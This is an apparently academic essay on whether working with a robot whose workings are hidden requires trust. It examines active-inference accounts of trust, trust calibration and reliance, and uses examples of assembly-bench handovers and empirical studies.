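# Trust as a precondition for working with robots whose inner workings are hidden

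## Working with a robot whose workings are hidden

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot pursue a shared goal through actions that depend on each other. The person usually cannot see what produces the robot's movements, and researchers disagree about what is needed to make up for this. Some think the person must trust the robot. Others think that trust helps only when the robot is trustworthy, that designers should make robots easier to understand, or that a person can depend on a robot without trusting it.

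A worker at an assembly bench might get parts from a robot arm. The arm picks a bracket out of a bin, carries it across the bench and holds it out for the worker, who takes it and bolts it to a frame. Occasionally the arm stops partway, still holding the bracket. It may be yielding because the worker's hand came too close, it may be replanning (computing a different path), or something may have failed.

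A robot arm that has stopped moving looks the same from the bench whether it is yielding to the worker, is replanning its path, or has failed. The right response depends on which it is. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, describes mechanisms behind all three in its guidance on robots that work near people. A robot that monitors its distance from the operator halts when the gap gets too small and can carry on once the operator moves away, so the worker should step back. Some robots instead take another path around the person, who should keep clear while the robot replans. A robot also stops when its control system detects a failed safety function. Waiting is useless then, because the robot should resume only when an operator deliberately restarts it from outside the shared space.

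Krenn, Reinboth and colleagues (2021), in *It's your turn!*, simulated a similar situation in virtual reality. Participants stood across a conveyor belt from an industrial arm that was packing parcels of rubber ducks into a box. The instructions told them only to watch and to help if needed. After two or three parcels the arm stopped, and the correct response was to pack the next parcel by hand. For one group, the gripper halted above the parcel with no other signal. In the first round, 6 of the 34 people in that group took over at once. Most of the others did so within the time limit, bringing the total to 31, but first they looked back and forth between robot and parcel, tried to give the parcel to the arm, or gestured at it to continue. In the second round, 28 of 35 acted immediately.

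Nobody had explained to the participants why the arm stopped, so they presumably carried a rule about what to do next into the second round. Their situation was also easier than that of the worker at the bench, because a virtual arm cannot crush a hand and a stop called for the same response both times. Adding a signal did not always make the robot easier to understand. When the researchers projected arrows of light running down the gripper, participants tended to read them as a request to hand the parcel to the robot.

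People also interpret a robot's pauses as they would a person's. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), a paper on hesitant robot motion, notes that people use hesitation to negotiate who goes first or to show that they are unsure. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work that found a pause can make a robot arm look uncertain, or as though it were reconsidering. That impression may have nothing to do with the real cause, which could be a loss of air pressure in the gripper.

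### Sharing a space and sharing a task

Much of what people call collaboration with robots is only working near them. EU-OSHA distinguishes three arrangements. In coexistence, people and robots share a workspace but no task, as when a worker passes a delivery robot in a corridor. In cooperation, they share a goal but do independent tasks, and the agency's example is a robot that prepares parts for an assembly worker. In collaboration, they also divide the subtasks in time and space, as when a person and a robot lift a heavy object together.

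The bench case is close to the line between the last two. If the arm laid each bracket on a tray, the worker could pick it up at any time, and a pause would cause a delay of a few seconds at most. Because the worker takes the bracket straight from the gripper, both have to be at the same place at the same moment, and neither can complete the transfer alone. This dependence makes the work collaboration, and it also makes the pause hard to deal with. A stricter classification, by Schmidtler and colleagues, reserves the word for work that involves contact between person and robot. Onnasch and Roesler (2020), in *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, review that scheme together with an older one by Scholtz, which includes the role of bystander. A bystander shares only the space with the robot, yet still needs some mental picture of what it will do, if only to avoid a collision.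 People therefore have to guess at a robot's behaviour even when they aren't collaborating with it, but in collaboration their own next move depends on the guess.

Handovers like the one at the bench are probably less common than the marketing of "collaborative robots", or cobots, suggests. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which EU-OSHA cites, 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots in their workplace. *What are Cobots?*, by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, ranks arrangements from a fenced cell up to "responsive collaboration", where the robot adapts to human movements in real time. The federation says a large share of the cobots now in use are not engaged in true collaboration. The nine manufacturing experts interviewed for *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020) described most cobot use as low-level interaction, such as pressing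 start and stop buttons. Nine interviews are a small sample, but they are consistent with the federation's assessment.

*Robotics — Safety requirements* (BSI, 2025), the British edition of the current international safety standard, drops the term "collaborative robot" on the view that only an application can be collaborative. An application is the robot together with its task, tools and surroundings, so the same arm could be part of a collaborative application when it shares a bench with a worker but not when it runs behind a fence.

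### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Everyday talk of "trusting a robot" mixes up trust, trustworthiness and reliance, which can vary separately. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust in this sense is the worker's attitude, while trustworthiness is how far the robot merits reliance for a given task and setting. A robot arm may be trustworthy with dry steel brackets and much less so with oily ones. Reliance, which some studies call dependence, is the worker's behaviour in letting the arm act or acting on its signals.

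A worker's trust in the arm, their reliance on it and its trustworthiness can each change without the others. A worker who trusts the arm completely may still fetch a bracket by hand because the bin is nearer. A newcomer who is deeply suspicious of it may take every bracket it offers because the line moves too fast to do anything else. If a gripper pad wears out overnight, the arm becomes less trustworthy, but the worker trusts and relies on it as much as the day before. Calibration, the match between a person's trust and the robot's trustworthiness, has then gone wrong without any change in the worker.

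Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. At the bench, the worker believes that the arm has dropped nothing all week, comes to trust it, and intends to take the next bracket from it. Whether the worker does so also depends on workload, time, and the effort needed to use the machine. Lee and See therefore say that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Several meta-analyses now cover experiments on what raises trust, but a factor that raises trust need not change what people do.

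A worker can rely on a robot too much or too little. The usual names for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. In a case of misuse, the worker assumes that the arm is yielding whenever it pauses and reaches into the gripper without looking up, until one day the arm has paused to replan and swings. In a case of disuse, the worker sees a run of stops that make no sense from the bench, switches the arm off, and carries brackets by hand, although the arm was stopping exactly as its designers intended. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and an unexplained safety stop is similar to a false alarm.

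Both failures have a long record outside robotics. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. EU-OSHA lists both extremes as hazards in workplaces with robots. Too little trust can make workers anxious and distracted, and too much can make them less vigilant.

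Misuse often accompanies too much trust, and disuse too little, but they are not quite the same thing. The suspicious newcomer on the fast line may be misusing the arm without overtrusting it. Asking that person to trust the arm less would achieve nothing, but slowing the line might help.

### Three reasons why a robot is opaque

Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, call the worker's position "epistemic vulnerability". The system's internal dynamics are out of the user's sight, so the user has to rely on inference to understand what the machine does, how it does it, and how its actions change with context. The word "vulnerability" fits the bench well, since a wrong inference there can cost a bracket or a finger. They add that opacity may breed suspicion about the machine's goals. (The published article has "lack of opacity" at this point, evidently a slip,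 since Schoeller and colleagues wrote "opacity" in their preprint.)

A worker needs a mental model of the robot arm that is accurate enough to act on. Schoeller and colleagues do not ask for full understanding, and they argue that a good mental model has to be simpler than the thing it models. Few people who use a smartphone, for example, could explain its operating system.

How hard it is to get such a model depends on why the arm is opaque. Writers on algorithms commonly distinguish three reasons, which need different remedies.

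The first reason a robot's workings may be hidden is secrecy. For example, a manufacturer might not disclose that its robot arm halts whenever a hand comes within 30 centimetres. The manufacturer knows exactly why the arm stops, so disclosing the rule would solve the problem.

A robot's workings can also be hidden from workers because they lack expertise. The rule may be in the manual, and the controller may log an error code for every stop, but neither helps a worker who cannot understand them. Training or a plain-language display would help. This kind of opacity seems common in factories. The experts interviewed for *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* felt that using cobots collaboratively and flexibly still took traditional robotics skills.

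Disclosing a robot's workings or training people to understand them helps little when the difficulty is the complexity of a trained network. Some robots run on a learned policy, a mapping from sensor input to movement that is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. The handover robot in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) is a small-scale example. Its model learned from a human operator how to adapt the timing and position of a handover, though in a user study it still performed well short of a robot controlled by a human in this way. If such a robot pauses, there may be no line of code that explains the pause. An engineer with complete access to the system finds a large set of numbers. The problem grows with vision-language-action models, which are much larger networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movement.

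When the robot follows a secret rule or has an unreadable manual, the worker can rely on a technician who knows why the arm stops. If the robot runs on a learned policy, the technician may also be judging it largely by how it has behaved so far, though with more test data.

### The argument for trust, step by step

The case that collaboration requires trust takes Schoeller and colleagues two sentences to state. Spelled out, it has four steps:

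1. The causes of the robot's behaviour are hidden from the user.
2. The user must therefore infer those causes from what the robot does.
3. Smooth interaction requires the user to be confident in that inference, and in the predictions that follow from it.
4. So collaboration requires trust.

An invented example shows why the third step adds something to the second. Suppose that of every 100 pauses, 60 are yields, 30 are replans and 10 are failures. A worker who knows these proportions and sees only a motionless arm should guess that it is yielding. That is the best guess available, but it is wrong four times in ten. Now suppose the gripper tilts slightly in 8 of the 10 failures, 3 of the 30 replans and 1 of the 60 yields. Of the 12 pauses with a tilt, 8 are failures, so a tilt means failure about two times in three. The worker can now make a much better inference, but might still hesitate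 when deciding whether to reach into the gripper.

The move from the third step to the fourth has two gaps. First, on Lee and See's definition, a worker can be confident about what the arm will do without trusting it, for example when they are sure that it will drop the next bracket. Schoeller and colleagues close this gap by defining trust as confidence that something will behave in beneficial ways that one can predict. They develop the idea within active inference, a theory on which perception and action both serve to reduce expected surprise. Second, what is needed for "smooth" work with a robot may not be needed to work with it "at all". Most of the people in the duck factory got the parcel into the box in the first round, but few did so smoothly. Schoeller and colleagues also describe trust as a widely recognised precondition of successful human-machine interaction, but they cite Lee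 and See, who make the weaker claim that trust guides reliance.

Four views divide over these steps:

- The view that collaboration requires trust, which is that of Schoeller and colleagues, accepts all four.
- The view that trust should match reliability amends the third step, and with it the fourth, because confidence in a wrong inference is what leads the worker to reach into a moving gripper.
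- The view that robots should be readable disputes the first step, since designers can make an arm move in ways that reveal what it is about to do.
- The view that reliance is enough rejects the fourth step, on the ground that safeguards, habit or the lack of an alternative can keep a worker taking brackets from an arm that the worker does not trust.

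## The case that collaboration requires trust

Schoeller and colleagues base their argument on active inference, a theory developed mainly by their co-author Friston. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and some of its predictions depend on what a partner will do. A worker who reaches for a bracket without looking up has predicted where the robot arm will be holding it. Schoeller and colleagues take trust to be the confidence behind such a reach.

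### Prediction and the feeling of control

People make such predictions with a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce observations. It consists of a prior, which gives the probability of each cause before any evidence, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of an observation if a certain cause is present. A worker who believes that 60 of every 100 pauses are yields, and that the gripper tilts in 8 of every 10 failures, has a small generative model of the arm. The first belief is part of the prior and the second is part of the likelihood.

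In the theory, "surprise" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. If the worker thought there was a 95% chance that the arm would hold out a bracket, the surprise is about 0.05 when it does and about 3 when it doesn't. Exact surprise is often too hard to compute, so the theory uses an approximation called free energy. The worker can reduce surprise by changing the model, for example by concluding that the arm has failed. The worker can also change the world, for example by stepping back so that the arm moves again as predicted.

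People have to act before they know how things will turn out, so they can only reduce the surprise they expect. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes how to do this as an algorithm. The agent uses its model to simulate each possible course of action, scores the resulting futures by how good they are and how much it would learn from them, and favours the action with the best average score. Each belief has a precision, which is the confidence attached to it, formally defined as the inverse of its variance. A plan has high precision when the person is confident that it will lead to the expected result.

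Schoeller and colleagues hold that feelings adjust this confidence. In their account, people feel good when their prediction errors shrink faster than they expected and bad when errors unexpectedly pile up. Good feelings then raise the precision of the current plan, and bad feelings lower it. They offer this as an explanation for an older finding that people in a good mood trust more readily.

People also work out which events they caused by comparing predictions with results. You seem to lose control of your arm when someone else lifts it, because you feel a movement you didn't predict, and when you try to lift it under anaesthetic, because you predict a movement that never comes. When the predicted and actual sensations match, the best explanation is that you moved the arm yourself, and you feel in control of your actions and their results. Psychologists call this feeling a sense of agency.

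### Acting through a robot

Tools can become part of this loop between action and perception. In their preprint, Schoeller and colleagues give the example of a driver, for whom "I am driving my car" becomes "I am driving to Liverpool". The driver has learned how the car responds to the wheel and pedals, much as people learn what their own limbs do, and can now think about the journey.

A robot is a harder case than a car because it has its own perception-action loop. Whether the handover at the bench succeeds depends partly on what the arm senses and does, which the worker doesn't control. The worker can still plan as if the arm were under control if its responses are predictable enough. Schoeller and colleagues call this "virtual control". They define trust as the precision of action plans that involve another agent, so trust extends the sense of agency beyond the body.

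They measure a person's control using empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent could send into the world through its actions and pick up again through its senses. Suppose the robot arm has a panel with four buttons. One press can carry two bits of information from the worker's hand to the worker's eyes if each button produces a visibly different movement, but none if all four produce the same movement. Empowerment depends on what the worker could do with the buttons, whether or not they ever press one.

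This is why feedback is so important in the model. Schoeller and colleagues call interactive feedback a necessary condition for extending a person's perception-action loop to a machine, and note that the longer the delay, the weaker the empowerment. If a lamp on the arm lights up the moment its sensors detect a hand, the worker soon learns what a hand does to the arm, but if the lamp comes on ten seconds later, the worker may never connect it with the hand. People who get too little feedback may also go looking for it. Operators' curiosity is an important source of accidents with industrial robots, and Schoeller and colleagues suggest that curious operators are trying to reduce their uncertainty about the machine.

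A robot arm that lifts parts too heavy for the worker extends what the worker can do, but it also adds ways for the job to go wrong that the worker can't prevent. In the model, empowerment makes people more vulnerable as it extends their control, so they need more trust.

People may want the added control even without trust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Users who felt that the chatbot made them more capable mostly kept using it after serious errors. One of them, a medical student, shrugged off an invented figure in investment advice: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." This fits the claim that people are drawn to tools that extend their control, but fits less well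 with the claim that the extension requires trust. However, a chatbot's wrong figure is easier to dismiss than a robot arm's wrong position.

### Ability, benevolence and boredom

Older accounts of trust, by Muir and by Mayer and colleagues, divide what people look for in a partner into ability and benevolence. A robot arm has no good or ill will, but Schoeller and colleagues give benevolence a meaning that fits machines by placing it and ability at different levels of a hierarchy of action. Fine movements, such as typing, are at the bottom. Above them are goals, such as writing a paragraph, and then plans, such as getting a paper accepted. Ability is the quality of the robot's movements at the low levels, and benevolence is the match between its goals and the person's at the high levels.

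A robot arm at a workbench could have ability without benevolence, or the reverse. An arm that never drops a bracket is able, but it isn't benevolent if someone has programmed it for speed regardless of whose hand is in the way. Another arm might always give way to the worker but often lose its grip. The worker has to be confident in both the arm's ability and its benevolence, and confidence in one gives no reason for confidence in the other.

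It is harder to see how the worker could judge the high level. Schoeller and colleagues say that people infer shared goals from shared behaviour, which may be why they take more readily to partners that mimic them. They also see mimicry as useful in design, since people can predict a similar partner by using themselves as the model. But the inference is unsafe, because a manufacturer could make an arm copy the worker's rhythm without changing when it stops for a hand. The worker would then trust the arm more even though it was no more trustworthy.

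Trust also changes over time. Schoeller and colleagues adapt a sequence from research on close relationships, in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. A new worker watches what a robot arm does, starts to depend on it after some trial and error, and eventually stops checking. Meanwhile, older ways of doing the job lose their appeal because the worker now expects errors to shrink at the faster rate the machine made possible.

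They label the final stage over-reliance and propose boredom as a sign of it. Surprise would then be a sign of under-reliance, since a worker who keeps being surprised by the arm has a poor mental model of it and will rely on it less. The order of terms in the abstract suggests the reverse, but the article's body and key points link boredom to over-reliance. A system monitoring the worker could use both signs to adjust how much feedback it gives.

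Boredom may be a sign that a worker finds the robot arm predictable, but it seems a poor guide to over-reliance. A worker who relies on an excellent arm exactly as much as it deserves has few prediction errors to deal with, and is probably bored too. Research on chatbots offers slight evidence that boredom is linked to predictability. In *End Users’ Interactions with ChatGPT, its Impact on Trust and Emotion*, a master's thesis that starts from the model of Schoeller and colleagues, Páez Velázquez (2025) asked 110 people how predictable they expected a conversation with ChatGPT to be and how predictable it had turned out. In conversations about personal reflection, people whose two answers were close together tended to report more boredom. The correlation was weak and did not appear in conversations about practical tasks, and Páez Velázquez did not measure over-reliance.

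### How low trust shortens a plan

In Schoeller and colleagues' model, trusting a partner means having precise beliefs about how the partner will respond to one's actions. These beliefs let a person plan far ahead before the future becomes too uncertain. Without them, the person can make only short-term plans and will be unsure which is best. This uncertainty is unpleasant, and the person becomes more likely to go back to familiar ways of doing the job alone.

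A hypothetical example shows how quickly the number of steps a worker can plan ahead shrinks as the robot arm becomes less predictable. Suppose that in each step of a job, the worker acts and the arm responds. If the worker predicts each response correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, a plan holds for *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.95, the plan is more likely than not to hold for 13 steps (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51) but not for 14 (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). If *p* is 0.70, the plan is more likely than not to hold for only one step, because 0.70² is 0.49.

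A worker with a horizon of 13 steps can lay out bolts for the next dozen brackets and get on with another task between handovers, while a worker with a horizon of one step has to watch each handover before deciding what to do next. Raising *p* from 0.70 to 0.80 lengthens the horizon only from one step to three, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens it from 13 steps to 68. A small doubt about a nearly perfect robot therefore shortens the horizon by more steps than a large doubt about a mediocre one.

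The example is simpler than real work. People replan after a surprise, so one wrong prediction seldom ruins everything that follows. Failures also tend to come in runs, as when a worn gripper pad drops one bracket after another. *p* is the rate at which the worker's predictions come true, but the worker plans using the rate they believe is true. A worker who believes the rate is 0.95 when it is 0.70 will plan 13 steps ahead, and about half the time will be wrong by the second step.

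### Does a trusted robot feel like part of oneself?

If trust extends the sense of agency, one might expect people to feel more in control as a robot gets better at helping them. Experiments with robots have found something close to the opposite. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm towards a small can with a joystick. Software blended each person's command with its own:

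output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0 the person steered alone, and at α = 1 the software chose the direction. As α increased, the arm took shorter paths, but participants felt less that it was obeying them. Kille, Robens and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Task Performance*, found the same trade-off in a simulated wood workshop, where people worked with a lightweight robot at four levels of automation. Higher automation improved performance but weakened people's sense of agency and feeling of absorption in the work.

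Collier and colleagues explain their result by the same comparison between prediction and outcome that Schoeller and colleagues use. Participants presumably expected the arm to go where they pushed the joystick, and their sense of agency tended to be weaker the more the arm's direction differed from the one they had commanded. But the loss of agency didn't stop them from using the help. When participants could set α themselves, they steered entirely alone in only about 5% of trials. In about half of the trials, the average setting stayed near 0.5, where the dial started.

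Schoeller and colleagues could reply that virtual control concerns results. The worker at the bench doesn't steer the arm and so has no expectation about its exact path. As long as the bracket arrives, the prediction that matters has come true. This seems reasonable, and Collier and colleagues' experiment can't refute it because they did not measure trust. It does mean that a questionnaire about felt control doesn't measure trust, and the phrase "a sense of virtual control" makes felt control and trust easy to confuse.

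Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) report more favourable evidence in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*. They tested people alone and together with the humanoid robot iCub. Participants showed signs of a "vicarious" sense of agency over the robot's actions. The effect was stronger in people who, before the experiment, had been more inclined to see robots as having intentions.

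The method behind this finding is disputed. It uses intentional binding, the tendency to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Many researchers treat binding as a sign of agency that doesn't rely on self-report. Schoeller and colleagues hope the neuroscience of agency will supply objective measures of this kind for trust. They mention a brain response that occurs about a tenth of a second after a stimulus and is weaker when the person caused or predicted it.

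*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) gives reason for caution about using binding to measure how people feel about machines. The study's 46 participants used a motorised arm to move a cursor to a virtual button, either alone, with another person or with a computer that pulled them towards a target it had selected. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average sense of agency was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with a person and −2.24 with the computer. Yet their average estimates of the delay between the button press and the tone that followed did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Binding did track reported agency among people who worked with a human partner, but it is a poor measure of how people feel about machines if it does not reflect a drop of almost five points on a six-point range.

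### A robot that can be relied on to fail

If trust were only precision, a worker who has learned that the arm drops 95 of every 100 brackets would have to trust it as much as an arm that delivers 95. An outcome with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for both arms, so the precision, which is the inverse of the variance, is about 21 for both. An arm that delivers 70% of its brackets has a variance of 0.21 and a precision of less than 5. The worker would therefore have to trust the arm that drops nearly everything more than four times as much as the one that delivers most of its load.

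The planning example has the same flaw. The worker can still plan 13 steps ahead with an arm that nearly always drops the bracket, perhaps by putting a padded tray under the gripper. The worker is then predicting the arm's behavior correctly, and even working with it in a sense, but nobody would say the worker trusts the arm to hand over parts.

The definition therefore has to include benefit, as Schoeller and colleagues' verbal definition does. Active inference can also represent benefit. Murray-Smith and colleagues explain that an agent in this theory has a preference prior, a probability distribution over the states it would like to be in. Future surprise then covers undesirable states as well as unexpected ones. In this sense, a person is "surprised" by a body temperature of 35°C even if thermometer readings led them to expect it. A dropped bracket is surprising in the same way to a worker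 who expected the arm to drop it, so plans that depend on the arm score badly however well the worker can predict its behavior.

Schoeller and colleagues leave benefit out of their formal definition of trust. They equate trust with precise beliefs about how the partner will respond, and describe an untrusted partner as one whose responses are uncertain. By that standard, the arm that drops everything counts as trusted, because its response is predictable. The objection therefore refutes the formal definition but not the verbal one. One could repair the formal definition by requiring both precise beliefs about the partner and a good score for the plans that rely on it.

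*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) describes a later simulation in which an agent played an investment game with four scripted partners. In each round, the agent had 10 units and could invest up to 5. If the partner cooperated, the agent made a net gain of half a unit per unit invested. If the partner defected, it lost the investment. The agent separately estimated its confidence, or precision, in its model of each partner. Confidence rose when the agent had given the partner's actual response a probability above one half and fell when that probability was below one half. Payoffs did not directly affect confidence.

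A partner who defects every time is easy to predict in this game and so earns high confidence. Across the simulations, confidence was lower when a partner's responses were more surprising (a partial correlation of −0.66) and had almost no relation to payoff (0.09, with a margin of error that included zero). Shah and Pashea designed the confidence measure to track predictability, so the result mainly confirms that it still did when the agent was choosing partners and learning about them. They call it confidence in a model of the partner and distinguish it from a judgement that the partner is good to deal with, which trust in the everyday sense also requires.

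In the simulation, higher confidence made the agent commit more firmly to the plans that looked best, but did not directly improve its beliefs about its partners. When Shah and Pashea let the agent track its confidence without acting on it, its choices became more scattered, but its total payoff did not clearly change. They also had one partner turn hostile at round 31, cutting that partner's chance of cooperating from 70% to 10%. The agent's earlier confidence could still influence its choices after the change. The worker whose robot's gripper pad wore out overnight is in a similar position, but may get hurt before seeing enough evidence to lose confidence in the robot.

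### More trust or less

In the model, precision varies by degree, and so do its effects. As precision falls, a worker's plans get shorter, the work becomes more stressful and working alone becomes more attractive. The model contains no value below which collaboration stops. Schoeller and colleagues write that a person who lacks trust is "less likely" to choose plans that involve the robot, which is a much weaker claim than that the person cannot carry them out.

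A worker who can look only one step ahead can still take the next bracket, and a handover requires little more than that. The duck packers who hesitated over the stalled arm managed in much the same way. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that *seamless* collaboration requires trust than to the claim that all collaboration does.

Schoeller and colleagues could answer that a threshold does exist, at the point where a plan that involves the robot looks worse than the best plan without it. The model does imply such a threshold, but its position depends on the alternatives as much as on trust. A worker who doubts a mediocre arm may carry the brackets by hand if they weigh 2 kilograms, but will probably keep using the arm, with the same doubts, if they weigh 40, so no particular level of trust is necessary in both cases.

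Some tasks may come close to strictly requiring trust. Two partners carrying a long panel down stairs must each commit to several steps at once, and neither can stop to check after each one. A worker who plans only one step ahead can't do this safely with any partner. The amount of trust a collaboration needs would then depend on how far ahead the task forces people to commit, and the planning argument is strongest when they must commit far ahead.

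### A finding or a definition

It is unclear whether any evidence could count against the thesis. If trust is the precision of plans that involve another agent, then anyone who carries out such a plan with some confidence has some trust, and "collaboration requires trust" is nearly true by definition. Asking people wouldn't settle the matter, because the beliefs in the model are probability distributions that the brain is supposed to maintain below conscious thought. A worker could sincerely say "I don't trust that thing" and still, according to the model, trust it.

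Critics have long made a similar complaint about the free energy principle, the general idea behind active inference. In a comment under Brains' *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston on a philosophy website, the reader Wolfgang Stegemann argues that a principle that can accommodate any observation explains none of them. By Stegemann's account, Friston regards the principle as a mathematical truth and only the specific models built on it as testable, which Stegemann dismisses as a way of avoiding scrutiny. A website comment carries little weight, but the distinction is sensible, and it implies that the thesis about trust can only be an empirical claim if it belongs to a specific model.

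Schoeller and colleagues describe how to get such a model. Researchers would observe people working with a partner, adjust an active-inference model until it reproduced the people's choices, and use it to infer how precise their beliefs were. They would then check which of these precisions correlates with established measures of trust. Schoeller and colleagues call their formulation "somewhat hypothetical" and leave open which precision that would be. Their main candidate is the precision of beliefs about transitions, meaning what the partner will do next if the person does a certain thing. The second is the precision of the likelihood, meaning how clearly the partner's behaviour reveals its hidden state. The third is the precision of the person's prior beliefs about which plans to consider.

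Whether trust follows the precision of the likelihood or of the transitions matters for the argument from opacity. A worker may know exactly what a yielding arm, a replanning arm and a failed arm will each do next, and still be unable to tell which of them is standing motionless over the bench. The worker's beliefs about transitions are then precise, and all the imprecision is in the likelihood. The case for trust starts from hidden causes, which is a problem of likelihood, but the argument about planning ahead is about transitions. More regular behaviour would help with transitions, and a status lamp with the likelihood. Until someone finds out which of the two people's trust follows, designers can't use the model to decide which to work on first.

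The thesis by Páez Velázquez is a first attempt to test the link between prediction and trust. Each participant had one practical and one reflective conversation with ChatGPT. After each conversation, participants who found ChatGPT more predictable than they had expected also tended to report a larger rise in trust. Predictability statistically accounted for the effect of conversation type on trust in the second conversation but not in the first. The evidence is limited because all the measures were questionnaires completed minutes apart, and because the predictability scale included items on whether ChatGPT shared the person's values, which is close to asking about benevolence.

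Páez Velázquez's results on emotion went against a simple reading of the theory. In the reflective conversations, people whose expectations had been further off reported more positive feelings. She suggests that their errors may have shrunk faster than they anticipated, as happens in play. This would fit the theory, which links good feelings to the rate at which errors shrink. But the theory could also have explained the opposite result, in which people with more accurate expectations felt better, so it is hard to disprove unless researchers measure that rate directly.

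Very little of this work has tested the model on people who work with robots. Shah and Pashea simulated both the agent and its partners, Páez Velázquez studied a chatbot, and Murray-Smith and colleagues say their paper includes no implementation or evaluation. The experiments with robot arms and with iCub measured the sense of agency, which is only one part of the model.

Another line of research shows that the missing test is practical. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes experiments in which people supervised a mobile robot as it collected objects. They helped it when it asked and stepped in when they thought it would fail. The researchers treated each person's trust as a hidden quantity, estimated it from behaviour alone, and found that the estimates corresponded to the trust people reported. Their aim was to let the robot decide when to ask for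 help, and they did not define trust as precision. A similar experiment could test Schoeller and colleagues' claim by varying the robot's predictability separately from its success rate and recording how many steps ahead people would commit themselves.

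## The case for matching trust to reliability

If the worker at the bench trusted the robot arm more, they could plan further ahead, but if the arm were unreliable, those longer plans would soon fail. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, therefore want trust to match the machine's reliability. The worker should trust a reliable arm a lot and an unreliable one only a little, and should adjust their trust in the same arm according to what it is carrying.

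People who hold this view accept most of the argument that collaboration requires trust, but they add that trust helps only if it is about as strong as the robot's record justifies.

### From trust in people to trust in machines

In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might shape how people deal with automation much as it shapes how they deal with each other. The psychologist Bonnie Muir built a theory on this idea in the 1980s. She borrowed part of it from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who had derived the sequence of predictability, dependability and faith from research on romantic couples. Schoeller and colleagues also use this sequence.

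In the first days at the bench, the worker can judge only the arm's predictability, which is whether it does the same thing each time. Dependability is a judgement about the arm itself, and the worker can make it only after seeing the arm in situations where it might have failed, such as when a bracket was oily or a hand was in the way. Faith extends to situations that haven't come up yet, like a new part that arrives next month. Each stage goes further beyond the evidence than the one before, so faith is the easiest to get wrong.

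The stages don't always come in that order. Muir and Moray tested operators of a simulated process plant in 1996 and found roughly the reverse, with faith mattering most at the start. This makes sense if newcomers know little about a machine except what someone has told them it is for. A worker who has just heard the supplier's presentation may have a lot of faith in the robot arm without being able to predict what it will do next.

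Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 that trust in organisations rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. Integrity means that the partner keeps to principles the other person accepts. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition, but they prefer to define trust as an attitude. They argue that if trust were defined as an intention or a behaviour, researchers could easily confuse its effects with those of workload or the operator's self-confidence.

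Sheridan also listed seven components of trust: reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, explication of intention (how well the machine shows what it is about to do), usefulness and dependence. Reliability and robustness are properties of the machine, familiarity grows with the user's experience, and dependence describes how much the user needs the machine. Only some of the seven are reasons to think the machine will work. A worker who can't lift a 40-kilogram part alone depends heavily on a robot arm and so has a reason to care whether it is reliable, but this dependence isn't evidence of the arm's reliability.

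Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without determining it, and that this guidance matters more when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand fully and the situation calls for responses that no procedure covers. Trust matters less in stable settings where people can follow procedures. By this reasoning, a worker who collects brackets from a tray at fixed times needs little trust in the robot arm that fills it, but one who has to interpret an unexplained pause needs more.

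### What it means for trust to fit

Lee and See draw a graph with trustworthiness along the bottom and trust up the side. A diagonal line marks the points where the two match. Above the line people overtrust the machine, and below it they distrust it. Sheridan later used a similar plot.

A person's trust can match a machine's average reliability and still be badly wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a robot arm delivers 99% of dry brackets and 60% of oily ones, and half the brackets are oily. A worker who expects it to deliver about 80% of all brackets is right about the overall rate, but watches the dry ones more than necessary and the oily ones too little. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because large differences in the machine's capability produce only small differences in trust. They also want trust to have specificity, which means attaching to particular functions of the machine.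 A worker might reasonably trust the arm's grip but not its ability to detect a hand.

The graph depends on measuring trust and trustworthiness on the same scale. Researchers might measure trustworthiness as a success rate, but they usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and it isn't obvious what success rate corresponds to a score of 5 out of 7. They can often tell that trust is moving in the wrong direction, for instance when it rises while a robot gets worse, but it is much harder to tell whether someone trusts a robot exactly the right amount.

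### What raises trust in robots

Most experiments have tested what makes people trust a robot more. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined the results available up to 2010. It analysed correlations between trust and other factors separately from the results of experiments that compared groups.

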